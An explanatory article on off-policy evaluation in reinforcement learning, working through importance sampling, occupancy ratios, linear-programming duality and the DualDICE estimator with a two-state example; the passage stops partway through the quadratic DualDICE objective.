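# Estimating a policy's value from logged data of unknown origin: convex duality and the DICE estimators

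## What is being estimated, and why can the logs not simply be averaged?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions made under other rules. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, where a decision rule is called a "policy". A hospital with treatment records might want to know how patients would fare under a new dosing protocol, or a shop might want to know what a new recommendation system would earn. Running the new policy would answer the question, but Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, point out that collecting new data is often expensive, dangerous or ethically problematic in fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving.

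Often nobody can state the rule that produced the logs either. *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of logs left by humans. The DICE ("distribution correction estimation") estimators address this case. They learn how much more or less often each situation would arise under the new policy than in the logs, and reweight the logs to match. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) presented an early member of the family. It uses convex duality, which turns one optimisation problem into another that has the same optimal value and is easier to solve from samples.

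### Policies and their value

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. At each step, the policy π picks an action a in the current state s with probability π(a|s). The environment then returns a reward r = R(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a). The first state is drawn from an initial distribution μ_0. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

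Rewards far in the future count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With this, Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, define the value of a policy as

ρ(π) = (1−γ) · E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor 1−γ turns the sum into a weighted average. A policy that earns 1 at every step therefore has value 1. Equivalently, ρ(π) is the expected reward at the final step of a process that stops after each step with probability 1−γ.

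There are two standard ways to compute this number, and the DICE estimators use both. One goes through the Q-function. Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for someone who takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation: Q^π(s,a) equals R(s,a) plus γ times the expected Q^π at the next state, with π choosing the next action. Averaging over initial states and π's first actions gives

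ρ(π) = (1−γ) · E[ Q^π(s_0, a_0) ]

The other way goes through the occupancy d^π, the discounted frequency with which π visits each state-action pair:

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

These frequencies sum to one, and the value is the average reward under them:

ρ(π) = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) · R(s,a)

The Q-function adds up the rewards that follow a starting state and action, and the occupancy lets us group the same rewards by the state and action that earn them.

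### A two-state example

Suppose an environment has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always do what their names suggest. The process starts in state 1. A step in state 2 earns a reward of 1, whichever action is taken, and a step in state 1 earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.5. The policy being evaluated, called the target policy, always switches. Each of the four state-action pairs makes up a quarter of the logs.

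Under the target policy, the process starts in state 1 and alternates between states 1 and 2, earning rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. The discounted sum is 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.03125 + … = 2/3, and multiplying by 1−γ = 0.5 gives a true value of 1/3. The Q-function gives the same result. It satisfies Q^π(1, switch) = 0.5 · Q^π(2, switch) and Q^π(2, switch) = 1 + 0.5 · Q^π(1, switch), so Q^π(1, switch) = 2/3 and Q^π(2, switch) = 4/3. Multiplying the starting state's 2/3 by 1−γ again gives 1/3. The value can also be computed from the occupancy. The process is in state 1 at the even-numbered steps, which have total weight 0.5 · (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, and state 2 has the remaining 1/3. Since the policy earns a reward of 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1, the value is 1/3.

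Now average the rewards in the logs. Half the records come from state 2, so the average is 1/2, which is 50% too high.

Discarding every record whose action the target policy would not have taken does not fix the average. The two "switch" pairs remain, still in equal numbers, and their average is still 1/2. The target policy puts twice as much weight on state 1 as on state 2, because it starts in state 1 and later steps are discounted. Filtering on actions does not correct the mix of states, so a correction has to account for which states the policy's own choices would lead to.

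### Weighting whole trajectories

The classical correction does this by working on trajectories, meaning recorded runs of states, actions and rewards over H steps. Suppose a known rule π_b, the behaviour policy, chose the logged actions. Weight each trajectory by how much more probable it is under π than under π_b. The environment's transition probabilities appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves a product of action ratios:

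W = [π(a_0|s_0) / π_b(a_0|s_0)] × … × [π(a_{H−1}|s_{H−1}) / π_b(a_{H−1}|s_{H−1})]

The importance sampling estimate is the average, over the logged trajectories, of each trajectory's total discounted reward multiplied by W and by 1−γ. It is unbiased for the first H steps, as long as π_b gives some probability to every action that π might take. It does not require the Markov property.

Its weakness is how large W can get. Suppose a coin-flipping behaviour policy generates the trajectories in the two-state example. The target policy always switches, so W is 2^H if all H logged actions are "switch", which happens with probability 1/2^H, and zero otherwise. The average of W is 1, as it should be, but the average of W² is 2^H, which is 1,048,576 at H = 20. With 10,000 logged trajectories of that length, there is about a 99% chance that none of them matches and the estimate is exactly zero. A single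 match raises the estimate to about 35, so it can never be close to 1/3.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this growth the curse of horizon in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. If the one-step ratios are independent and identically distributed, the second moment of the whole weight is the one-step second moment raised to the power of the horizon. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) state the rule in this form in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, and find the same difficulty in molecular simulation, climate attribution and the evaluation of language-model agents from logged interactions. The second moment of the whole weight grows exponentially with the horizon whenever the one-step second moment is above 1, as in the example, where it is 2.

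Discounting helps, and it helps more in this example than in most problems. With γ = 0.5, everything after the tenth step carries less than a thousandth of the total weight, so an analyst could cut the trajectories there with little loss of accuracy. At γ = 0.99, the same precision takes nearly 690 steps, and 2^690 has more than 200 digits. Per-decision importance sampling refines the method by weighting each reward only by the action ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. In the two-state example, this keeps the variance bounded for any horizon, but only because γ is small. Once γ exceeds 1/√2, about 0.71, the weights grow faster than the discount shrinks them.

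Importance sampling can fail even on easy problems. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one state, two actions, uniformly random logs and a deterministic target policy. A moderately large dataset has enough information to evaluate any policy in this setting, yet the variance of importance sampling still grows exponentially with the horizon.

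All of this also assumed that someone knows π_b. If nobody does, the textbook advice, for instance in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to estimate it from the data and plug in the estimate, but small errors can then compound. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) bounds the bias over H steps at (1/(1−δ))^H − 1 times the true value when the estimated action probabilities have a relative error of at most δ. For a 5% error, the bound is about 1.8 times the true value at 20 steps and about 168 times at 100. The paper also constructs an environment in which the bias does grow exponentially.

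However, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that an estimated behaviour policy often gives a lower error than the true one. This is compatible with the bound, which covers the worst case when the behaviour policy is estimated on separate data. Hanna and colleagues estimate it on the same data that they reweight, which corrects for chance variation in the logged actions.

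Neither result helps much when no single policy produced the logs. Suppose the logs in the two-state example came from two operators, one who always stays and one who always switches. Each contributed the same number of 20-step trajectories, half starting in each state. All four state-action pairs are again equally common, so anyone who counts the actions taken in each state will conclude that the behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. Ordinary importance sampling then gives each of the switcher's trajectories a weight of 2^20. The correct weight for those that begin in state 1 is 2, because the switcher produced half of all the trajectories that begin there. Logs pooled from several clinicians or software versions have this structure, which can't be detected from the action counts.

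### Weighting single steps instead

Jiang and Xie locate the way out in the Markov property. In their one-state problem there are exponentially many action sequences, but they all pass through the same state, and importance sampling pays a heavy price for telling them apart. The alternative is to weight individual steps. Write d^D(s,a) for the frequency of each pair in the logs, and define the occupancy ratio

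w(s,a) = d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a)

Multiplying and dividing by d^D inside the occupancy formula for the value gives

ρ(π) = Σ_{s,a} d^D(s,a) · w(s,a) · R(s,a) = E_D[ w(s,a) · r ]

where E_D means an average over the logs. This identity is the basis of every DICE estimator that computes the value by reweighting rewards. For the two-state example the quantities are these:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | d^D | d^π | w | Q^π |
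|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | switch | 0 | 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | stay | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 5/3 |
| 2 | switch | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

Only the last row has both a reward and a positive weight, so the reweighted average is 1/4 · 4/3 · 1 = 1/3, the true value. The second moment of w is 20/9 and does not depend on the length of the original trajectories. If the exact ratio were known, 10,000 independent records would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.006.

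A step-level weight is the average of the trajectory weights over all trajectories that pass through the same state-action pair at the same time. Averaging usually reduces noise, but not always. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) built two-step problems in which weighting by exact step-level ratios does worse than plain importance sampling. In one of them, the variance is 0.32 with step-level ratios and 0.2304 with plain importance sampling. The cause is covariance between the weighted rewards at different steps, which can rise even as each term becomes less noisy. Step-level weights do better over long horizons. Under mild conditions, the variance of plain importance sampling grows exponentially with the horizon, while in some cases the variance with step-level weights grows at most quadratically.

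The reduction in variance also depends on states recurring. If every history leads to its own state, as in a branching tree, there is nothing to average over. For such trees, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proves that no unbiased estimator can have variance below a certain limit without extra knowledge. Chen and colleagues add that a ratio of long-run frequencies is not enough to estimate quantities that depend on the trajectory itself, such as the chance of reaching a given state within ten steps.

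### Estimating the ratio with a known behaviour policy

So far the ratio has come from a table that no analyst would have. The logs are samples from d^D, and there are no samples from d^π at all, which rules out the usual methods for comparing two distributions. Liu, Tang and colleagues got round this in 2018 by using the structure of the decision process. They assumed that a single known policy π_b had produced the logs, and split the ratio in two:

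w(s,a) = [d^π(s) / d^D(s)] × [π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)]

The second factor is known. In the two-state example with a coin-flipping logger, it is 2 for "switch" and 0 for "stay". The first factor compares how often the two policies visit a state, and is 4/3 for state 1 and 2/3 for state 2. For "switch", multiplying the two factors gives the table's values of 8/3 in state 1 and 4/3 in state 2.

To find the first factor they used a balance that any occupancy must obey. The discounted visits to a state equal its share of the starts plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

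d^π(s′) = (1−γ) μ_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d^π(s) π(a|s) T(s′|s,a)

For state 1 in the example, the balance is 2/3 = 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/3. Replacing d^π with the ratio times the log frequency turns the balance into a condition on the logged transitions. But for each state s′, this condition requires an average over all the records that arrived there, and in a large state space the logs seldom contain two records that arrive at exactly the same state.

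They multiply the imbalance at s′ by a test function f(s′) and average over the whole log, which needs only one record per arrival. The candidate ratio is correct exactly when this average is zero for every f. The algorithm therefore searches for the f that gives the largest average imbalance and adjusts the ratio to make it small. In their experiments with continuous states, the ratio was a neural network and f came from a kernel class, for which the inner search has a closed-form solution. They also showed that, for a properly normalised ratio, the error in the estimated value equals the average imbalance when f is the target policy's value function. The largest average imbalance over any test class containing that function therefore bounds the error.

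A ring with an odd number of states shows what the method gains. The behaviour policy moves clockwise with probability p, and the target policy moves anticlockwise with probability p. By symmetry, both policies visit every state equally often, so the state factor is 1 everywhere and only the one-step action ratio remains. If p is 0.8, that ratio is 1/4 for a clockwise move and 4 for an anticlockwise one. The trajectory weight is instead the product of these ratios over H steps, and its second moment is 3.25^H, or about 17 billion at 20 steps.

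Liu, Tang and colleagues tested the estimator on a taxi grid world with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic-light simulator. In the taxi world with undiscounted average reward, it came close to an oracle that averaged trajectories from the target policy, and it beat both importance sampling and naive averaging of the logs. Its estimates improved with longer trajectories, while those of importance sampling got worse. Knowing the behaviour policy's exact action probabilities made these tests easier. In the taxi world, for example, the behaviour policy blended the target policy with a slightly earlier stage of the same training run.

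The estimator needs the ratio π/π_b for every record in its training objective, and again in its final estimate. Nachum and colleagues raise two objections. First, the method requires a single known logging policy that depends only on the current state, but real logs often come from several unknown policies. Second, even when π_b is known, the one-step ratios can vary so widely that they disturb the training. *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2019) addresses part of the first objection with a min-max method that accepts several logging policies but still has to estimate a policy from the data.

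### What a behaviour-agnostic method has to work with

DualDICE and the estimators that followed it drop π_b altogether. The term for this is "behaviour-agnostic", and the inputs are short enough to list:

- transitions (s, a, r, s′), whose state-action pairs follow some unknown distribution d^D;
- a sample of initial states from μ_0;
- the target policy π, at least in the form of a routine that returns an action for any state;
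- the discount factor γ.

The method assumes that every pair π visits also occurs under d^D, with a ratio below some finite bound. It must work without a record of who or what chose the logged actions, how many different rules were used, or what probability any rule gave to any action. It must also work without formulas for the rewards, the transition probabilities or d^D, and without trying new actions. It does not require information about which transitions belong to the same trajectory or in what order they happened.

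In the two-state example, the input consists of shuffled records such as (1, switch, 0, 2), the starting state 1, a target policy that always switches, and γ = 0.5. The method must use these to find the weights 8/3 and 4/3, even though it cannot evaluate the numerator or denominator of either ratio.

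## How can the value be computed without knowing who collected the data?

The weights 8/3 and 4/3 must come from an equation that an analyst can check using only logged transitions. The DICE estimators get one by writing policy evaluation as a pair of linear programs, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solving one program gives the Q-function, and solving the other gives the occupancy. Nachum and Dai trace the linear-programming approach to decision processes back to Manne in 1960 and Denardo in 1970.

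### The flow constraints

The balance that Liu and colleagues used for states, in which discounted visits equal the share of the starts plus the discounted arrivals, also holds for state-action pairs. An arrival comes one step after the visit that led to it, so it counts only γ times as much. The only addition is a factor for how often π picks the action in question:

d(s′,a′) = π(a′|s′) · [ (1−γ) μ_0(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) T(s′|s,a) ]

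These are the flow constraints, one for each state-action pair. In the two-state example there are four of them:

- d(1, stay) = 0
- d(1, switch) = 1/2 + 1/2 · [d(1, stay) + d(2, switch)]
- d(2, stay) = 0
- d(2, switch) = 1/2 · [d(1, switch) + d(2, stay)]

Both "stay" entries are zero because the target policy never stays. The other two equations then give d(1, switch) = 2/3 and d(2, switch) = 1/3, which is the occupancy from the earlier table.

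The flow constraints have exactly one solution in any environment, as long as γ is below 1. If two functions satisfied them, the starting shares would cancel in their difference, so the difference would equal γ times itself after the environment and π had moved it one step along. Moving it along can't increase its total absolute size, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the difference must be zero. *AlgaeDICE* (Nachum, Dai and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same conclusion by noting that the system's matrix is invertible. Adding up the constraints over all pairs shows that the total of d is (1−γ) plus γ times the total, so the visits sum to one without a separate constraint.

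### Two linear programs with the same value

The program over d looks for the occupancy with the highest average reward:

maximise Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) R(s,a), subject to the flow constraints.

This maximisation allows only one d, which is d^π, and the objective at d^π is ρ(π). Nachum and Dai call the program over-constrained and conclude that we can replace the objective with any other function of d, even a constant, without changing the solution.

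The rewards appear only in the objective, so the occupancy doesn't depend on them. An analyst who has the ratio d^π/d^D can therefore also use it to evaluate other quantities recorded in the logs. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) lists rewards, costs and visitation probabilities among the quantities that a single fitted ratio can evaluate.

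The program over Q is:

minimise (1−γ) · E[ Q(s_0,a_0) ], subject to Q(s,a) ≥ R(s,a) + γ · E[ Q(s′,a′) | s,a ] for every pair.

Here s′ is the next state from the environment and a′ is the next action from π. The constraint is the Bellman equation with "equals" relaxed to "at least". Any Q that satisfies the constraint is at least as large as Q^π everywhere, because replacing Q with the right-hand side never raises it, and repeating this converges to Q^π. Q^π therefore minimizes the objective, and the minimum value is again ρ(π).

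In the two-state example, the constraints on the two "switch" pairs are Q(1, switch) ≥ 0.5 · Q(2, switch) and Q(2, switch) ≥ 1 + 0.5 · Q(1, switch). Substituting the second into the first gives Q(1, switch) ≥ 2/3. The program minimises 0.5 · Q(1, switch), so the solution has Q(1, switch) = 2/3 and the policy's value is 1/3. The constraints then force Q(2, switch) to equal 4/3. For the "stay" pairs, Q can be any number from 1/3 upwards in state 1 and from 5/3 upwards in state 2. The target policy never reaches these pairs, so they don't affect its value.

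The two programs agree because of an identity that the rest of the method uses repeatedly. Multiply each flow constraint by Q at that pair and add them all up. For any function Q whatsoever, this gives

(1−γ) · E[ Q(s_0,a_0) ] = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) · ( Q(s,a) − γ · E[ Q(s′,a′) | s,a ] )

If Q satisfies the constraints of its program, the bracket on the right is at least R(s,a), so the left-hand side is at least ρ(π). It equals ρ(π) when Q = Q^π.

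The two programs can rarely be solved as written. Each has one constraint for every state-action pair, so there may be infinitely many, and every constraint involves unknown transition probabilities.

### From the programs to the logs

The standard remedy is to move the constraints into the objective. The result is called a Lagrangian. It multiplies each constraint of the Q program by a weight and adds the products to the objective. These weights turn out to be the occupancy, so we can call them d from the start:

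L(Q,d) = (1−γ) · E[ Q(s_0,a_0) ] + Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · ( R(s,a) + γ · E[ Q(s′,a′) | s,a ] − Q(s,a) )

We now minimise over Q the maximum of L over non-negative d. If Q violates its constraint at some pair, the bracket there is positive, and increasing d at that pair raises L without limit, so the minimisation must avoid any such Q. Similarly, the coefficient of Q at each pair is the amount by which d violates the flow constraint there, and if it isn't zero, changing Q at that pair can lower L without limit. The saddle point, where changing Q alone can't lower L and changing d alone can't raise it, is at Q^π and d^π, and L there equals ρ(π).

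The sum still weights each pair by d, which the analyst can't sample. As with the value formula earlier, multiply and divide by d^D, and let ζ(s,a) = d(s,a)/d^D(s,a) be the new unknown:

L(Q,ζ) = (1−γ) · E[ Q(s_0,a_0) ] + E_D[ ζ(s,a) · ( r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ) ]

This is valid as long as d^D covers every pair that π visits. The solution for ζ is the occupancy ratio w, even though Yang and colleagues write the constraints on Q as equalities, which allows ζ to be negative during the search.

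An analyst can estimate every term of L(Q,ζ) for any candidate Q and ζ. The last column of the table shows what each term contributes in the two-state example, using starting state 1 and the logged record (2, switch, 1, 1).

| Term | How to estimate it | Contribution in the example |
|---|---|---|
| (1−γ) · E[Q(s_0,a_0)] | Take the sampled initial states, draw an action from π in each, and average Q | 0.5 · Q(1, switch) |
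| E_D[ζ(s,a) · r] | Average ζ times the logged reward | ζ(2, switch) · 1 |
| γ · E_D[ζ(s,a) · Q(s′,a′)] | Take the logged next state, draw a′ from π, and average ζ times Q | 0.5 · ζ(2, switch) · Q(1, switch) |
| −E_D[ζ(s,a) · Q(s,a)] | Average ζ times Q at the logged pair | −ζ(2, switch) · Q(2, switch) |

One next state per record is enough, because L is linear in Q(s′,a′) and one draw gives an unbiased estimate of its average. If there are few actions, the analyst can average Q over π's probabilities instead of drawing a′. Van der Laan and Kallus note that several draws per record also reduce the noise.

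### Where the behaviour policy would have entered

No term in the table contains π_b. It would have appeared if the programs had been about states instead of state-action pairs.

*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) starts from an optimization problem over state values V(s). Its constraint averages over the reward and next state that follow when π acts in s. But a different policy, π_b, chose the actions in the logs, so each record must be weighted by π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), as in the estimator of Liu and colleagues.

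Suppose an analyst in the two-state example uses the correct state weights, 4/3 and 2/3, but leaves out the action factor. The record (1, stay, 0, 1) then counts as an arrival in state 1, although the target policy would have switched to state 2. Arrivals in state 1 add up to 1/2 instead of the correct 1/3. Including the action factor corrects the total to 1/3, but computing that factor requires knowing the logger's probabilities.

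A program over state-action pairs doesn't require knowing the logger's policy because it conditions on both the state and the action. Once these are fixed, the environment's response has the same distribution whoever chose the action. The analyst then draws the next action a′ from π and ignores the logger's next action. The data distribution d^D does depend on the logger, but the method only averages over samples from it, without needing its value at any pair.

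It may seem strange that the method can still find a weight of zero for (1, stay) without knowing how often anyone stayed. To see how it does this, let Q be 1 at that pair and 0 everywhere else. The initial-state term is zero, since π doesn't stay in state 1, and the next-action term is zero for the same reason. All that remains of the terms in Q is −1/4 · ζ(1, stay). At the saddle point the terms in Q must cancel, so ζ(1, stay) has to be zero. Setting Q to 1 at (1, switch) instead gives

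1/2 + 1/8 · [ ζ(1, stay) + ζ(2, switch) ] − 1/4 · ζ(1, switch) = 0

which holds with the true weights, since 1/2 + 1/6 − 2/3 = 0. The 1/8 and the 1/4 are just averages over the shuffled records. This means that the two operators from the previous section, one who always stays and one who always switches, cause no trouble. Their pooled transitions look the same as a coin-flipper's, and the weights come out the same.

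The method requires the recorded state to contain whatever influenced both the logged action and its outcome. Suppose a clinician chose treatments partly by how ill patients looked, and nobody wrote that down. The recorded outcomes of a treatment would then depend partly on which patients the clinician chose for it, and a new policy that chose differently would get different outcomes.

Without π_b, there is more to learn, because ζ and Q are now functions of both state and action. However, Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2020) show in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* that, with a finite table of states and actions, their pair-level estimator reaches the lowest variance possible with large samples, while the state-level estimator that uses π_b does not. They suggest that explicit action ratios may still help when data are scarce. An analyst who knows π_b can use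 it by writing ζ as an unknown state weight times the known action ratio.

### Double robustness

The value of L at the Q and ζ that the search finds is an estimate of ρ(π). This estimate has double robustness, meaning that with unlimited data it is exactly right if either Q or ζ is right, even if the other is wrong.

If ζ is the true ratio w, then averaging with weights w over the logs is the same as averaging over d^π. By the identity above, all the terms in Q cancel, and E_D[w · r] = ρ(π) is left. This can be checked in the two-state example by writing x for Q(1, switch) and y for Q(2, switch):

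L = 0.5x + 2/3 · (0.5y − x) + 1/3 · (1 + 0.5x − y) = 1/3

The x terms cancel (1/2 − 2/3 + 1/6 = 0), as do the y terms (1/3 − 1/3 = 0), so L is 1/3 for every Q.

If Q is the true Q^π, the Bellman equation makes the bracket r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) average to zero at each state-action pair. The choice of ζ then has no effect, and the initial-state term gives 0.5 · 2/3 = 1/3. In general, L(Q,w) = L(Q^π,ζ) = ρ(π) for any Q and any ζ.

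When both are wrong, subtracting L(Q,w) from L(Q,ζ) gives the error:

L(Q,ζ) − ρ(π) = E_D[ ( ζ(s,a) − w(s,a) ) · ( R(s,a) + γ · E[ Q(s′,a′) | s,a ] − Q(s,a) ) ]

The error is thus the average product of the mistake in the ratio and the Bellman residual, which is the amount by which Q fails to satisfy the Bellman equation. Tang and colleagues prove the state-level version of this formula. If both factors are small, their product is much smaller. Suppose that ζ and Q are both 10% too high everywhere in the example. The estimate from either one alone is 0.367, but L is 0.330, only 1% below the true value.

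If ζ is too large by a fraction a and Q by a fraction b, L is off by −ab times the true value, so combining the two is worse than using either alone when a and b are both greater than 1. For example, if both functions are three times their correct values, each estimate on its own is 1 and L is −1. The error in L is then 4/3, twice the error of either estimate alone.

Double robustness concerns the bias of the estimate and doesn't guarantee a lower variance. Tang and colleagues show that, when the initial states and the transitions are independent samples, the variance of the combined estimate equals the variance of the Q-only estimate plus a term from the logs, so it is never lower than with Q alone. It can be lower than with the ratio alone if Q is accurate enough to explain most of the variation in the rewards.

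Agreement between the estimates is also weak evidence that they are right. Uehara and colleagues consider the case where Q and the ratio are both linear combinations of the same features, and each is fitted using the other's class as the test functions. The Q-only and ratio-only estimates are then identical. The combined estimate equals them too, because the fitted ratio makes the terms in Q cancel for every Q in the class, including the fitted one. All three estimates therefore match even when poor features make them wrong.

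Missing data are a more basic problem. If the logs contained no (2, switch) records, the ratio would be undefined at a pair where the target policy spends a third of its discounted time. L would still give the correct value with the true Q^π, but the logs would contain no reward for that pair, so we couldn't use them to confirm that any candidate for Q^π was the true one.

### Why not solve this problem directly?

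In principle, an analyst could represent Q and ζ with neural networks, search for the saddle point of L(Q,ζ), and report the value there. This is unattractive for two reasons.

The main difficulty is that L is linear in Q when ζ is fixed, and linear in ζ when Q is fixed. A linear function has no curvature to determine where its minimum is. In the two-state example with ζ = 1 everywhere, the coefficient of Q(1, switch) is 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so L can be lowered without limit by lowering Q(1, switch). At the correct ζ, the coefficient is zero and every Q gives the same L. Small errors in ζ can therefore cause large swings in Q, and vice versa. In the AlgaeDICE paper, Nachum and colleagues warn that this linear structure can cause numerical instability, and Yang and colleagues add that simultaneous gradient updates are not guaranteed to converge, even with a finite table.

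The other difficulty is that the search requires learning Q^π, which depends on the rewards. According to Nachum and Dai, learning such Q-values from single transitions is hard in practice without tricks such as a slowly updated second copy of the network that supplies the regression targets. Learning Q^π is also more work than finding the ratio requires, since the flow constraints determine d^π without any rewards.

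The freedom to change the objective is useful here. Setting it to zero removes the reward from L:

L_0(Q,ζ) = (1−γ) · E[ Q(s_0,a_0) ] + E_D[ ζ(s,a) · ( γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ) ]

Without the reward, the solution for ζ is still w, and the critic Q now only checks the flow constraints. Uehara and colleagues build their ratio estimator on this expression, choosing the ζ that minimises the largest violation over a class of critics. Nachum and Dai report that dropping the reward makes the optimisation behave much better in practice. However, the solution for Q is now zero instead of Q^π, so it contains no information about the value. The estimate has to come from E_D[ζ · r] alone and is no longer doubly robust.

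L_0 is still linear in both unknowns. Giving it curvature requires an objective that is strictly convex or concave in d, and the flow constraints keep the solution at d^π despite this change. DualDICE uses a function that measures how far d is from the data distribution.

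## How does Fenchel-Rockafellar duality give the DualDICE estimator?

DualDICE replaces the reward objective of the program over d with a curved one, the distance from d to the data distribution. Fenchel-Rockafellar duality can then turn the problem into one without constraints.

### The Fenchel conjugate

The theorem uses an operation called the Fenchel conjugate. For a function f of one variable, it is

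f_*(y) = max_x [ x·y − f(x) ]

The function f(x) = ½x² is its own conjugate. The slope of x·y − ½x² in x is y − x, so the maximum is at x = y and equals ½y². More generally, the conjugate of f(x) = |x|^p/p with p > 1 is |y|^q/q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, p = 3/2 gives q = 3.

*Convex Optimization Notes* gives a geometric reading. Among all straight lines with slope y, the line x·y − f_*(y) is the highest one that never rises above the graph of f. If f is convex and has no awkward jumps (the technical condition is lower semicontinuity), these lines together trace out f, so taking the conjugate twice gives back the original function:

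f(x) = max_y [ x·y − f_*(y) ]

For smooth functions, the x that attains the maximum in f_*(y) is the derivative f_*′(y). The definitions also work for functions of many variables, with x·y as a sum of products.

### The theorem and its proof

Let F and G be convex functions and A a linear map, such as a matrix, with transpose A_*. The Fenchel-Rockafellar theorem states that

min_x [ F(x) + G(Ax) ] = max_y [ −F_*(−A_*y) − G_*(y) ]

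Werner Fenchel had proved a version without the map A. In 1964, Rockafellar announced a more general theorem in *Duality Theorems for Convex Functions*, and the version above is a corollary of it.

The theorem requires F and G to each be finite somewhere and never equal −∞. It also requires a point x in the relative interior of the region where F is finite, such that Ax is in the relative interior of the region where G is finite. If a region is a single point, its relative interior is that point. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states the last condition differently, requiring the set of differences y − Ax, with G(y) and F(x) finite, to contain every point within some distance of zero.

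Nachum and Dai prove the theorem in four lines, assuming that F and G are also lower semicontinuous:

1. min_x [ F(x) + G(Ax) ] = min_x max_y [ F(x) + y·Ax − G_*(y) ]
2. = max_y { min_x [ F(x) + y·Ax ] − G_*(y) }
3. = max_y { −max_x [ (−A_*y)·x − F(x) ] − G_*(y) }
4. = max_y [ −F_*(−A_*y) − G_*(y) ]

Line 1 writes G as the conjugate of its conjugate. Line 2 swaps the minimum and the maximum. Line 3 moves A across the product, since y·Ax = A_*y·x, and turns the minimum into a maximum by changing signs. Line 4 applies the definition of F_*. Only the swap needs the interior condition. Without that condition, the right-hand side could be smaller than the left.

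### Removing the flow constraints

To measure the distance between d and the data distribution, DualDICE uses an f-divergence:

D_f(d‖d^D) = E_D[ f( d(s,a) / d^D(s,a) ) ]

With f(x) = ½x², this is half the average squared ratio. Among all d that sum to one, it is smallest when d equals d^D. In the two-state example, its value at d^π is half of 20/9, or 10/9.

The new problem is to maximise −D_f(d‖d^D) subject to the flow constraints, or equivalently to minimise D_f. Write P^πQ(s,a) for the expected Q at the next state-action pair, with π choosing the next action. Its transpose P^π_* adds up the arrivals at each pair. The flow constraints are then d − γP^π_*d = b, where b(s,a) = (1−γ)μ_0(s)π(a|s) is each pair's share of the starts. The pieces match the theorem as follows, with I for the map that changes nothing:

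| In the theorem | In this problem | Its conjugate or transpose |
|---|---|---|
| F | D_f(d‖d^D) | E_D[ f_*(y(s,a)) ] |
| A | I − γP^π_* | I − γP^π |
| G | 0 if Ad = b, otherwise infinite | (1−γ) · E[ Q(s_0,a_0) ] |

The conjugate of D_f is an average over the logs because the maximisation splits into a separate problem for each pair. The conjugate of G is simple because b is the only point where G is finite, which leaves the sum of Q times b. Using Q for the theorem's y and changing the sign gives

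min_Q (1−γ) · E[ Q(s_0,a_0) ] + E_D[ f_*( γP^πQ(s,a) − Q(s,a) ) ]

This problem has no constraints, and it has two averages, one over the initial states and one over the logged pairs. The transpose also removes the need to collect all the records that arrive at one state, because P^π goes forward from a logged pair to its next state.

The minimising Q, written Q*, gives the occupancy ratio through

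w(s,a) = f_*′( γP^πQ*(s,a) − Q*(s,a) )

This follows from line 3 of the proof, where the inner maximisation is over the occupancy.

With f(x) = ½x² and every pair in the logs, D_f is finite for any d, so the theorem's conditions hold if some d satisfies the flow constraints, as d^π does. If (2, switch) were missing from the logs, D_f would be infinite at d^π, the conditions would fail, and the new problem would have no minimum. One could lower Q(1, switch) by any amount, lower Q(2, switch) by twice as much, and adjust the "stay" values to keep every logged residual at zero. The first term would then have no lower bound.

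The choice of f can also leave the problem with no finite optimal Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, for example, uses f(x) = x log x, whose conjugate is e^(y−1). The recovery rule then returns an exponential, which is always positive, so no finite Q can give the "stay" pairs their correct weight of zero. The quadratic avoids this because its ratios can take any value, including zero.

### Bellman residuals as weights

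For the quadratic, the unconstrained problem is

min_Q (1−γ) · E[ Q(s_0,a_0) ] + ½ E_D[ ( γP^πQ(s,a) − Q(s,a) )² ]

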